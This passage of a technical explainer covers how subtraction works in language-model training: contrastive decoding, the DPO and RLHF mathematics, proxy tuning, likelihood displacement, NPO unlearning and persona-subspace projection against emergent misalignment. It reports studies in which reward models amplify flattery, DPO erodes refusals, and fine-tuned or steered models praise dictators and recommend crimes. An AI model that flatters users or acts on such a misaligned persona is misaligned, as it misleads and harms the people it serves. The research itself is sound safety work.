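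Like the selective steering methods, this leaves harmless text alone. But the subtraction may not be the most important part. Hu and colleagues also tried a version without subtraction. After the deletion, the model writes a brief criticism of its own answer, beginning with an apology, and then continues. This version did slightly better, with 4.53% harmful answers and a quality score of 55.95.

### Turning the contrast into training text

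Contrastive decoding has to compute the extra predictions whenever the model is used. In *UNIDETOX*, Lu, Isonuma and colleagues (2025) use it only once, to generate a training set. They fine-tune a copy of GPT-2 XL on hate speech, subtract its predictions from the original's under a plausibility constraint, and generate 640 short texts from the result. They then fine-tune other models on these texts. Because the training set is plain text, those models can have a different vocabulary from GPT-2 XL's.

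There is a mathematical reason why this should resemble negation. If the toxic copy's weights differ from the original's by a small task vector $\tau$, then for any text $x$

$$\log P(x) - \log P^-(x) \approx -\tau \cdot \nabla_\theta \log P(x)$$

The gradient on the right is the direction in which training on $x$ would move the weights. Training on texts with a high contrast therefore moves the model against $\tau$, much as subtracting $\tau$ would. This argument covers only GPT-2 XL, so it would take an experiment to show whether the texts also work on other models.

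Lu and colleagues compared the distilled text against negation and against the anti-expert-only version of DExperts. The table gives the results for three larger models on prompts about people with disabilities, a group the researchers had left out of the hate speech used for training. Toxicity is again the chance that at least one of 25 continuations is toxic, and the researchers computed perplexity with Llama 2 7B.

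| Model and method | Toxicity | Perplexity | Distinct three-word sequences | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-6.7B, unchanged | 82% | 17.3 | 0.44 | 34.4% |
| DExperts | 65% | 28.2 | 0.38 | 35.4% |
| Negation | 56% | 25.9 | 0.46 | 30.7% |
| Distilled text | 17% | 10.6 | 0.30 | 30.2% |
| Falcon-7B, unchanged | 53% | 10.7 | 0.46 | 39.3% |
| DExperts | 25% | 28.7 | 0.39 | 37.9% |
| Negation | 47% | 32.7 | 0.46 | 29.9% |
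| Distilled text | 27% | 7.9 | 0.25 | 34.0% |
| Llama 2 7B, unchanged | 49% | 8.6 | 0.45 | 41.7% |
| DExperts | 35% | 9.9 | 0.41 | 39.7% |
| Negation | 47% | 9.4 | 0.45 | 41.0% |
| Distilled text | 26% | 7.7 | 0.27 | 36.3% |

The distilled text reduced toxicity most on OPT and Llama 2. On Falcon, DExperts produced slightly less toxic output, although Lu and colleagues say the distilled text was best there too. DExperts' output was also slightly less toxic on prompts about the groups in the training data (30% compared with 33%).

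Training on distilled text lowered toxicity, but it also made the models' writing more repetitive, with far fewer distinct three-word sequences than before. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so the models' low perplexity probably doesn't mean they became more fluent. They also lost some general knowledge, scoring 4 to 5 points lower on MMLU, while DExperts lost at most 2 points and gained 1 on OPT.

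Negation worked poorly on every model except OPT. On Falcon, it lowered toxicity by 6 points but also lowered the MMLU score by more than 9. On Llama 2, it changed almost nothing, partly because of how Lu and colleagues chose the strengths. They aimed to keep the perplexity of DExperts and negation no more than 10% above the highest perplexity seen with distilled text. Judging by the test results, that allowed a perplexity of about 35 for Falcon but only about 10 for Llama 2, where they subtracted only 4% of the task vector. DExperts clearly reduced toxicity there under the same limit.

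It is also unclear how much of the distilled text's effect comes from subtraction. As a control, Lu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on ordinary GPT-2 text, generated without any contrast. This lowered toxicity from 82% to 59% on OPT and from 53% to 40% on Falcon, but only from 49% to 47% on Llama 2. The table shows results for the distilled text at the higher of two learning rates. At the lower rate, toxicity was 56%, 39% and 45%, only one to three percentage points lower than with ordinary text.

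Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use contrastive decoding to clean existing training data. They prompt a Qwen2.5 model to rewrite hate speech without the toxicity, and lower the logits of the tokens that a small toxic model scores highest relative to the main model. They leave all other logits unchanged, so a token like D in the earlier example can't rise above B and C. They chose this design because they think ordinary contrastive decoding suppresses too many informative tokens and can produce nonsense.

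Adding the contrast reduced toxicity much more than using the rewriting prompt alone. Before training on the rewritten texts, GPT-2 XL had a 54% chance of producing at least one toxic continuation in 25 tries. This fell to 48% after training on texts rewritten with the prompt alone, and to 26% with the contrast added. The two sets of texts were equally close in meaning to the originals, and perplexity was about the same. Shao and colleagues' full method, which also picks the best of several rewrites, lowered the chance to 18%, but GPT-2 XL's continuations then contained less than half as many distinct three-word sequences as before.

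These results come from a 3-billion-parameter rewriting model and a 0.5-billion-parameter toxic model. When Shao and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter rewriting model with the same toxic model, the contrast had almost no effect and made the text slightly worse. Niu and colleagues saw a similar decline as the size gap grew. A small anti-expert saves computing time, but it may not be much use with a large model unless it is paired with an equally small expert.

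## What does subtracting a reference model or a rejected answer do in training?

Unlike contrastive decoding, preference training does its subtraction while the weights are still changing, so the finished model runs alone.

Preference training normally keeps the trained model close to the reference model, whereas DExperts pushes the main model away from the anti-expert.

### Reward minus a penalty for change

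Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) begins with people choosing between pairs of answers. Engineers train a reward model to predict these choices by scoring each answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. But reward models make mistakes, and a language model trained only to raise its score may learn to exploit them. For this reason, RLHF usually penalizes the language model for moving away from the reference model, as the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains.

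The penalty is a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. For a given prompt, let $\pi(y)$ be the trained model's probability of writing answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ the reference model's. Then

$$\text{KL} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

This is the average difference in log-probability over the answers that the trained model writes, and it is zero only if the two models are identical. With $r(y)$ for the reward and $\beta$ for the weight of the penalty, training tries to maximize

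$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right]$$

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derive the best possible $\pi$, following earlier work. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the problem into minimizing

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}$$

This looks like another KL divergence, except that the terms in the denominator don't add up to 1. Dividing them by their sum, $Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$, gives a proper probability distribution:

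$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The quantity to minimize is now the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$, minus $\log Z$. Since $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the minimum is where the divergence is zero, so $\pi = \pi^*$. The best model is the reference model with each answer's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

Suppose the reference model gives an honest answer 30% of the time and a flattering one 70% of the time, and the honest answer gets a reward of 1 and the flattering one gets 0.

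| | Honest answer | Flattering answer | Log-ratio, honest | Log-ratio, flattering | $\beta$ × difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Optimum at $\beta = 1$ | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.58 | −0.42 | 1 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.25$ | 0.96 | 0.04 | 1.16 | −2.84 | 1 |

At a penalty weight of 1, the highest-scoring model still flatters the user almost half the time. A completely honest model would have an average reward of 1 and a penalty of $\log(1/0.3)$, or 1.20, for a total of −0.20. The untrained model's total is 0.30, and the highest-scoring model's is 0.42.

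The last column recovers the reward difference between the two answers, which is 1, from nothing but the two models' probabilities.

### The implicit reward in DPO

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is based on that last column. Solving the formula for the optimum for $r$ gives

$$r(y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \log Z$$

The first term on the right is the implicit reward. The second term is hard to compute because $Z$ is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's.

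Rafailov and colleagues combine this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of choices. It takes the probability that people prefer $y_w$ to $y_l$ to be $\sigma(r(y_w) - r(y_l))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. A reward difference of 1 means that they choose the better answer 73% of the time. Putting in the implicit rewards gives a loss for each pair of answers:

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right)$$

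Engineers can minimize this loss directly on a dataset of preferred and rejected answers. They don't need a separate reward model, and the language model doesn't have to generate text during training.

Subtracting the reference model's log-probability for an answer shows how much training has changed it. Suppose a long preferred answer goes from a log-probability of −120 to −117 during training, while a short rejected one goes from −22 to −24. The rejected answer is still far more probable because it has fewer tokens. After subtracting the reference, the preferred answer has gained 3 and the rejected one has lost 2, so training has moved both in the right direction.

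The size of each DPO update also depends on these differences. Updates are large when the implicit reward ranks the rejected answer above the preferred one, and they shrink as the ranking improves. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

With language models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF with a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In later comparisons, reinforcement learning did slightly better, according to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), but developers still use DPO widely because it is much simpler.

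DPO and the penalized objective have the same optimum only if the data reflect how often people disagree. Most datasets have a single label per pair, so the preferred answer wins 100% of the time instead of 73%. Because $\sigma$ approaches 100% only as the gap between the implicit rewards grows without limit, training can always lower the loss by widening the gap, however far the model has moved from the reference. Conservative DPO, a variant that Lambert describes, counters this overfitting by assuming that a fixed share of the labels are wrong.

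### Habits that the penalty preserves

The formula for the optimum also shows what happens to behaviors that the reward ignores. For any two answers $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(a)}{\pi^*(b)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(b)}\;e^{(r(a)-r(b))/\beta}$$

If the reward model gives the honest and the flattering answer the same score, the exponential is 1 and the trained model flatters 70% of the time, as the reference does, whatever the value of $\beta$. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a related result for tasks where answers are either right or wrong. As the penalty weight approaches zero, the optimal model approaches the reference model restricted to its correct answers. A bad habit that appears in half of the reference's correct answers would therefore still appear in half of the trained model's correct answers after ideal training.

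Training can also make a habit more common. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let $p$ be the reference's rate of flattery, and let $M_f$ and $M_h$ be the averages of $e^{r/\beta}$ over its flattering and honest answers. Then

$$\text{change in flattery} = \frac{p\,(1-p)\,(M_f - M_h)}{Z}$$

In the earlier example at $\beta = 1$, this gives $0.7 \times 0.3 \times (1 - 2.72) / 1.52 = -0.24$, which matches the drop from 0.70 to 0.46.

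Because these are averages of exponentials, a few answers with very high rewards can outweigh all the others. Suppose every honest answer has a reward of 1, while 90% of flattering answers have a reward of 0 and 10% have a reward of 3. Flattery then has a lower average reward than honesty (0.3 compared with 1). At a penalty weight of 2, training lowers the share of flattering answers from 70% to 66%, but at a weight of 1 it raises the share to 71%, and at 0.25 to 99.9%. A developer who tested this reward model with a strong penalty would think it discouraged flattery.

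In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favored agreeing with a user's mistaken belief, and that this changed the trained model's behavior in every configuration they considered. Their remedy subtracts a further penalty for such agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the reference model's level. This meets their goal, but if the reference model is already sycophantic 70% of the time, the trained model can be too.

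Some recent training leaves out the KL penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* cites 2025 research arguing that the penalty is too conservative for long chains of reasoning. In *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025), removing the penalty made little difference to the reasoning accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B. That result is little evidence about habits such as flattery, which don't affect whether a math answer is correct.

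Lambert describes experiments by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which reinforcement learning on a model's own outputs tended to find solutions close to the starting model, even without a penalty for moving away from it. The further a model moved, measured by KL divergence on the new task, the more of its earlier abilities it lost ($R^2 = 0.96$).

### Applying the log-ratio to another model

If the log-ratio captures what fine-tuning changed, it might be possible to add it to a model that never had that fine-tuning. Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, call this emulated fine-tuning. To imitate a fine-tuned 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, they compute

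$$\log P_{\text{70B base}} + \left(\log P_{\text{7B chat}} - \log P_{\text{7B base}}\right)$$

for every possible next token, and rescale the result into probabilities. This is the DExperts formula at a strength of 1, with the small chat model as the expert and its own starting point as the anti-expert.

In one example, a user asks where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. The small chat model favors places as answers but can't identify the right one. The large base model has learned the facts but tends to give a year instead of a place. The small models' log-ratio favors places over years, so combining it with the large model's predictions produces the right city.

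Preference training provides a justification for the formula. However a model was fine-tuned, it is the optimum of a KL-penalized problem in which the reward is the log-ratio between the model and its base model. If the two base models are the same, the formula returns the fine-tuned model exactly. Experiments must determine whether the same reward suits a different base model. Rescaling one token at a time also only approximates the optimum over whole answers.

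Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on the Llama 1, Llama 2 and Falcon families, with GPT-4 as the judge. They set the small fine-tuned model's score to 0 and the large one's to 1. Adding the small models' log-ratio to the large base model raised factual accuracy to nearly 0.7 and improved helpfulness by less. Adding the large models' log-ratio to the small base model improved helpfulness more than accuracy. Factual knowledge therefore seems to come mostly from pre-training, and helpfulness more from fine-tuning.

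The accuracy scores depend heavily on GPT-4. In a test on 100 answers, about half of which contained an error, GPT-4 and human annotators agreed only 61% of the time on whether an answer had one. Mitchell and colleagues checked 30 of the disagreements themselves and sided with GPT-4 in 77% of them.

They also got meaningless ratios for very unlikely tokens, so they ignored the large model's adjustment for tokens outside the small chat model's most likely ones. They report mild improvements, but the results are mixed. Factual errors per answer fell from 0.300 to 0.289 with the loosest cutoff and rose to about 0.35 with the two stricter ones.

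#### Proxy tuning

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) started from DExperts and reached the same formula, which they called proxy tuning in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. They also used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version to adjust larger base models.

| | Win rate on open-ended instructions | School mathematics | Toxic outputs | TruthfulQA, multiple choice | TruthfulQA, written answers |
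|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B chat model alone | 82.5% | 23.0% | 0.0% | 55.9% | 81.3% |
| 70B base model | 3.7% | 9.6% | 67.4% | 42.3% | 53.9% |
| 70B, proxy-tuned | 88.0% | 32.0% | 0.0% | 59.2% | 85.1% |
| 70B chat model | 90.4% | 51.8% | 0.0% | 68.3% | 79.6% |

Liu and colleagues report that proxy tuning closed 88% of the gap between the 70B base and chat models, averaged over the five tests, and 91% for the 13B models. These figures make the method look better than it is. The base models score very poorly on most of the tests because they haven't learned to follow instructions, so any chat model closes much of the gap. The 7B chat model alone closes about 76% of it at 70B and 87% at 13B. Proxy tuning did improve on the 7B chat model, but in mathematics it closed less than a third of the remaining gap to the 70B chat model.

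Proxy-tuning was less useful for programming. When the expert was a 7B model trained on Python code, the proxy-tuned 13B and 70B models did worse than the expert alone in three of four comparisons. Liu and colleagues suggest that a larger model's general pre-training adds little once the small model has specialized.

Proxy-tuning can make the large model produce text it would otherwise almost never produce. After the researchers fine-tuned the small expert on mathematics solutions that put four hash signs before the final answer, more than 99.7% of the proxy-tuned models' solutions did the same. A plausibility constraint might have blocked those tokens, since the base model assigned them very low probability. Omitting the constraint allows a new format, but it also removes the protection against meaningless ratios.

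The added log-ratio contains everything that fine-tuning changed, which matters when the goal is to remove an unwanted behavior. Mitchell and colleagues separated two parts of it by training one small model only to be helpful and another only to be harmless. They could then adjust the balance between helpfulness and harmlessness while the model was running by mixing the two log-ratios in different proportions. *Portable Reward Tuning* (2025) also treats the log-ratio as a reward that can be moved to a different pre-trained model, possibly one with a different architecture.

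### When the preferred answer loses probability

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between two log-ratios. With just two possible answers, the preferred one must gain whatever the rejected one loses. Real models can write countless other answers, and the loss ignores them. In this example, the honest answer is preferred and the flattering one rejected:

| | Honest | Flattering | All other answers | Gap between log-ratios |
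|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Honest answer gains | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 1.39 |
| Other answers gain | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.39 |

Both results have exactly the same DPO loss. In the last row, the model is less honest than before, and 70% of its answers are ones nobody rated.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is benign if the answers that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. Earlier researchers had attributed displacement to long answers, large datasets or limited model capacity, so Razin and colleagues tested it without these. They trained each model with DPO on one prompt, which asked whether it agreed with a statement, and one pair of single-token answers. The probabilities are averages over ten prompts, taken at the point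 in training where the drop was largest.

| Model | Preferred and rejected tokens | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes; another form of No |
| Gemma-2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah; other forms of No |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never; other forms of Sure |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other forms of Yes |

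The preferred token's probability fell by at least 0.21 in every run. When the two tokens had opposite meanings, as in the last row, the lost probability mostly went to the preferred word with different capitalization or spacing, which is harmless. When the tokens had similar meanings, it often went to words that meant the opposite of both.

#### Why would "No" over "Never" raise "Yes"?

A model computes a token's logit by multiplying the final residual stream $h$ by a vector $W$ that belongs to the token. To widen the gap between "No" and "Never", training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}}$. Razin and colleagues proved that, apart from a shift common to all other tokens, the log-probability of another token $z$ then changes in proportion to

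$$W_z \cdot (W_{\text{No}} - W_{\text{Never}})$$

Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, which stands for negation, with "Never" at 3, "No" at 2 and "Yes" at −2. The difference between "No" and "Never" is −1, so training moves $h$ toward less negation. A step of size 1 lowers the logit of "Never" by 3 and that of "No" by 2, and raises that of "Yes" by 2. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown by 1, as intended, but "Yes" has gained the most. (The toy keeps the token vectors fixed, while real training changes them too.)

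The subtraction cancels what the two answers share, which here is the meaning the developer wanted to keep. Preference training therefore calls for the opposite of the advice for steering vectors and anti-experts, which is to make the two sides as alike as possible. In preference training, the developer also wants the preferred answer itself to become more likely, and much of what makes it good may be in the part that cancels.

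#### Measuring similarity

For longer answers, displacement also depends on the hidden embeddings, the final residual stream vectors from which the model predicts each token of an answer. Razin and colleagues add these up over the whole answer, giving $S_+$ for the preferred answer and $S_-$ for the rejected one. They define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

$$\text{CHES} = S_+ \cdot S_- - \|S_+\|^2$$

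The score is zero if the two sums are identical, well below zero if they are perpendicular, and positive if the rejected answer's sum points in the same direction as the other but is longer. A higher score predicts more displacement.

To test the score, Razin and colleagues used it to rank the pairs in two general preference datasets, took 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking, and trained models on each group separately. On UltraFeedback, one of the datasets, the preferred answers lost more probability the higher the group's scores were, as predicted. In the lowest-scoring group, they gained probability. Edit distance, which measures how much the wording of two answers differs, didn't predict displacement.

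The score also depends on answer length. Hidden embeddings of different answers nearly always point in broadly similar directions, so a longer rejected answer has a larger $S_-$ and a higher score. Razin and colleagues therefore adjusted for length before using the score to filter data.

### Training a model to refuse

Displacement did damage when Razin and colleagues tried to make two chat models refuse unsafe requests more reliably. They had each model write two answers to every request, labeled refusals as better than other answers, and used a reward model to break ties. Because the models were already fairly safe, both answers were refusals for more than 70% of the requests. For those requests, DPO trained the models to prefer one refusal over another, much like preferring "No" over "Never".

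On the training requests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell by similar amounts on new requests. Training had no other goal, such as helpfulness, that could explain the change. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to compliant answers.

When only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores were kept, refusal rates rose instead of falling. Pairs of two refusals or two compliant answers tended to have high scores, so the filter mostly kept pairs with one refusal and one compliant answer, where the difference between the answers is refusal itself. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but refusal rates fell again when more were kept.

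Training on answers from a varied set of other models also avoided displacement, without any filter. So the displacement was caused by the similarity of the pairs rather than by DPO alone. But a higher refusal rate doesn't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless requests, and all the models tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

### Remedies for displacement

Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards a high probability for the preferred answer is the simplest remedy. Lambert gives a version that adds

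$$-\,\alpha\,\frac{\log \pi(y_w)}{\text{length of } y_w}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the term. In the example with three kinds of answers, $-\log \pi(y_w)$ is 0.51 if the honest answer rises to 0.6 and 1.61 if it falls to 0.2, so the two results no longer have the same loss. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, such a term prevented the drop in refusals, but filtering raised refusal rates more.

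Several methods change other parts of the loss. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) adds a term that keeps the total probability of the two answers constant. In the example, that total stays at 0.9 if the honest answer gains and drops to 0.3 if other answers gain, so the term would penalize only the drop. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) weakens the push against the rejected answer depending on the two answers' current probabilities. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence with other measures of distance. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) tries small changes to the model and favors those that make the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, instead of using only the gap between their probabilities.

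Filtering can throw away most of the data, so *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs and training on them differently, in a planned order. On Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, its method, MixDPO, did better than two methods that add a term to DPO's loss to protect the preferred answer. This doesn't contradict the refusal result, because UltraFeedback covers general instructions. Razin and colleagues think displacement is often benign there, since an ordinary question has many good answers. With an unsafe request, nearly every answer other than a refusal is bad.

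Developers may also avoid displacement through their choice of data. Lambert reports that two open models from 2025, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, learned from preferred answers from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and rejected answers from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. Answers from such different models probably resemble each other less than two answers from the same model, although a difference in quality doesn't guarantee a low CHES score.

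Another option is to have the model write new answers during training. If probability moves to a bad answer, the model will soon write that answer, and a good reward model will give it a low score. DPO on a fixed dataset has no such check. Lambert says displacement may be one reason reinforcement learning tends to do slightly better than DPO, but adds that displacement's exact effect in practice isn't well understood.

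### Subtracting without a preferred answer

Sometimes a developer has only examples of what the model should not write, such as private information. Gradient ascent uses such examples directly but soon destroys the model. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, take DPO's loss and leave out the preferred answer. For each unwanted answer $y$, the loss is

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right)^{\beta}\right)$$

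This can't fall below zero, while the objective in gradient ascent, $\log \pi(y)$, can fall forever. The update for each answer is the gradient ascent update multiplied by

$$\frac{2\,\pi(y)^\beta}{\pi(y)^\beta + \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^\beta}$$

At the start, the trained model and the reference are the same, so this weight is 1. At $\beta = 1$, it drops to 0.18 when the answer has become a tenth as likely as before, and to 0.02 when it has become a hundredth as likely. Subtracting the reference's log-probability thus measures how much training has already reduced the answer's probability. The weight depends heavily on $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.1$, it would still be 0.77 for an answer a hundredth as likely, and as $\beta$ approaches zero the method becomes gradient ascent.

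Negative preference optimization (NPO) slows the damage but doesn't cap it. Zhang and colleagues proved that, for a simple classifier, the distance from the starting weights grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. In the long run, taking ten times as many steps under NPO adds only a fixed distance.

The researchers tested NPO with the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. They used a statistical test to compare the edited model with one that had never seen the unwanted authors, and counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When the model had to forget 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, only NPO combined with ordinary training on the remaining authors passed while largely preserving the model's other abilities. This combination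 also passed at 50% and 90% after the researchers further tuned the balance between NPO and the ordinary training.

Passing this test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a p-value above 0.05 means only that the test found no clear difference between the models, which is more likely with less data. Some other methods also passed when the task was to forget 1% of the authors, which involves only 40 questions. Comparing methods on the same task is still fair, and NPO consistently did better than gradient ascent.

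Training on the remaining authors protected the model's other abilities, and giving this training more weight also improved forgetting, up to a point. Zhang and colleagues suspect that it preserves sentence structure and the usual form of an answer while NPO removes the specific facts. Like DPO, NPO lowers the probability of the unwanted answer without specifying which answers should become more likely instead, and the additional training partly guides that change.

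The outputs differed in ways that the scores don't fully reflect. Gradient ascent tended to produce repeated words or gibberish. Methods that trained the model to say "I don't know" often made it say this about common knowledge too. NPO with the additional training gave fluent, confident and wrong answers about the forgotten authors. These answers resemble those of a model that never learned about the authors, which was the goal, but a developer might prefer a model that says it doesn't know.

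NPO's slower, more controlled changes also don't make the removal permanent, as the return of the news text in the MUSE experiment showed.

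## Can subtraction prevent or remove emergent misalignment?

NPO and similar methods need examples of the answers a model should stop giving. Emergent misalignment is harder to target because most of the misbehavior never appears in the training data. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, as Nadaf recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026). They fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of this behavior disappeared, so the code alone can't explain the misbehavior.

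A disposition this broad is hard to measure. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6% on a larger set of 48. Most researchers use their scoring method, in which a judge model rates each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence. An incoherent answer therefore never counts as misaligned, so the coherence scores are needed to interpret a low rate.

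In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on harmful answers from one topic (medicine, finance or sports) and one task (advice, tutoring, critique or summarization), then tested them on all twelve combinations. Misalignment spread easily to other topics but less easily to other tasks. A developer who tests only advice could therefore miss harmful tutoring, or wrongly assume that summaries are just as bad.

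According to one explanation of emergent misalignment, a model learns during pre-training to represent many kinds of writers, including reckless and malicious ones. Fine-tuning on bad advice may then teach it that the writer is that kind of person, which would change its answers on every subject. If so, a few directions in the activations might represent the whole disposition, and subtraction could target them.

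### Finding the persona in advance

Nadaf looked for these directions in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model answered a question under a neutral system prompt. Nadaf then ran the answer through the model twice, once after a prompt describing the writer as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the writer as cautious. The answer's tokens are identical in both runs, so the difference in activations must come from the prompts, but it could reflect other differences between them, such as length.

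Nadaf repeated this with 12 pairs of prompts each for medicine, finance, sports and code. The main directions from different fields overlapped far more than chance, scoring 0.513 on a scale where random directions score 0.0008 and identical sets score 1. They overlapped less with directions for writing style (0.182), so they partly reflect style but mostly something else.

For the experiments, Nadaf kept up to four directions at each of three middle layers. Together with all their combinations, these directions form a persona subspace. If they are the columns of a matrix $Q$, projection removes the subspace from an activation $h$ by computing

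$$h' = h - QQ^\top h$$

With a single direction, this is the ordinary projection formula.

### Projection throughout fine-tuning

Nadaf fine-tuned the model with LoRA on risky financial advice and applied the projection at every token in every training step. Nadaf turned the projection off for testing, so the results reflect what the weights had learned without access to the persona subspace. The table also gives the share of answers to financial questions that still showed the recklessness in the training data.

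| Change during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Trained behavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7% | 90.2% |
| Persona subspace projected out of activations | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Random subspace projected out of activations | 27.5% | 89.4% |
| None, training only the layers' output matrices | 26.7% | 80.1% |
| The same, with the persona part removed from weight gradients | 26.6% | 81.9% |
| The same, keeping only the persona part of weight gradients | 11.5% | 50.7% |

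With the projection, the model gave no misaligned answers in 2,100 responses across three training runs. Average coherence rose from 85.9 to 96.3, so incoherent answers don't explain the result. The rate of misaligned answers also stayed at or near zero after a second pass through the data (0.02%, compared with 25.3% without the projection) and with training data about extreme sports (0%, compared with 25.9%).

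The last column shows that the original model, with no fine-tuning, also gave no misaligned answers in 400 tries. A developer could therefore have matched the headline result by skipping the fine-tuning, and the table gives no evidence that the projected model learned anything useful from fine-tuning.

Nadaf calls the result a failure because the trained behavior did not stay within 5 points of its normal level. But that standard was nearly impossible to meet, because the trained behavior was itself bad advice and was measured with the same alignment score as misalignment. Any method that made all the answers much better would have failed. Nadaf also fine-tuned a model on harmless data with the projection on, and it kept its trained behavior 100% of the time. This result shows little, because the model only had to give answers that scored well on the same alignment scale.

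It is also unclear whether the model failed to learn to give reckless advice or learned to give it only when the projection is on. The projection was off during the test, so a model of the second kind would also have scored zero.

The random subspace is a weak comparison because removing it changes almost nothing. Four random directions out of 5,120 contain on average 0.08% of an activation's squared length, and the persona directions contain much more. Nadaf acknowledges that a fairer comparison would remove other directions that the model uses equally heavily, but didn't run one.

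#### Why did the gradient projection fail?

Nadaf removed the part of each weight gradient that would train the layers' output matrices to write along the persona directions, but misalignment stayed at 26.6%. This is probably because an early layer can still learn to write something else, which the unchanged parts of later layers then turn into a shift along the persona directions. Projecting the persona directions out of the activations removes such a shift wherever it came from.

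The activation experiment trained seven kinds of matrix in each layer and the gradient experiment trained only two, so each result is best compared with its own baseline in the table.

### Removing the persona afterward

Projection did much less for a model that was already misaligned. Nadaf applied it while such a model generated text, and misaligned answers fell from 27.9% to 17.7%, a reduction of about 36% (confidence interval 17% to 52%). With a random subspace, the rate was 28.2%. The experiment doesn't show whether fine-tuning had created other routes to misaligned answers or projecting at three layers is too weak once the weights have changed.

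Adding the persona induced misalignment much more effectively than removing it reduced misalignment. Nadaf added the main persona direction to the original model, without any fine-tuning. When the added vector was 20% as long as a typical activation, 5.6% of answers were misaligned. At 30%, 45.4% were misaligned, well above the fine-tuned model's rate. A random direction of the same length produced no misaligned answers. With the persona direction at 50%, fewer than 5% of answers were still coherent.

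#### Three edits to the weights

Nadaf next tried to remove the persona permanently by editing weights. All three edits use the projection formula for weight matrices, $W - QQ^\top W$, which stops a layer from writing along the chosen directions. Nadaf measured the effect by comparing the log-probabilities of two fixed answers to each question, one misaligned and one aligned. The gap shows which answer is more probable under the model, but no judge evaluated the text the edited models generated.

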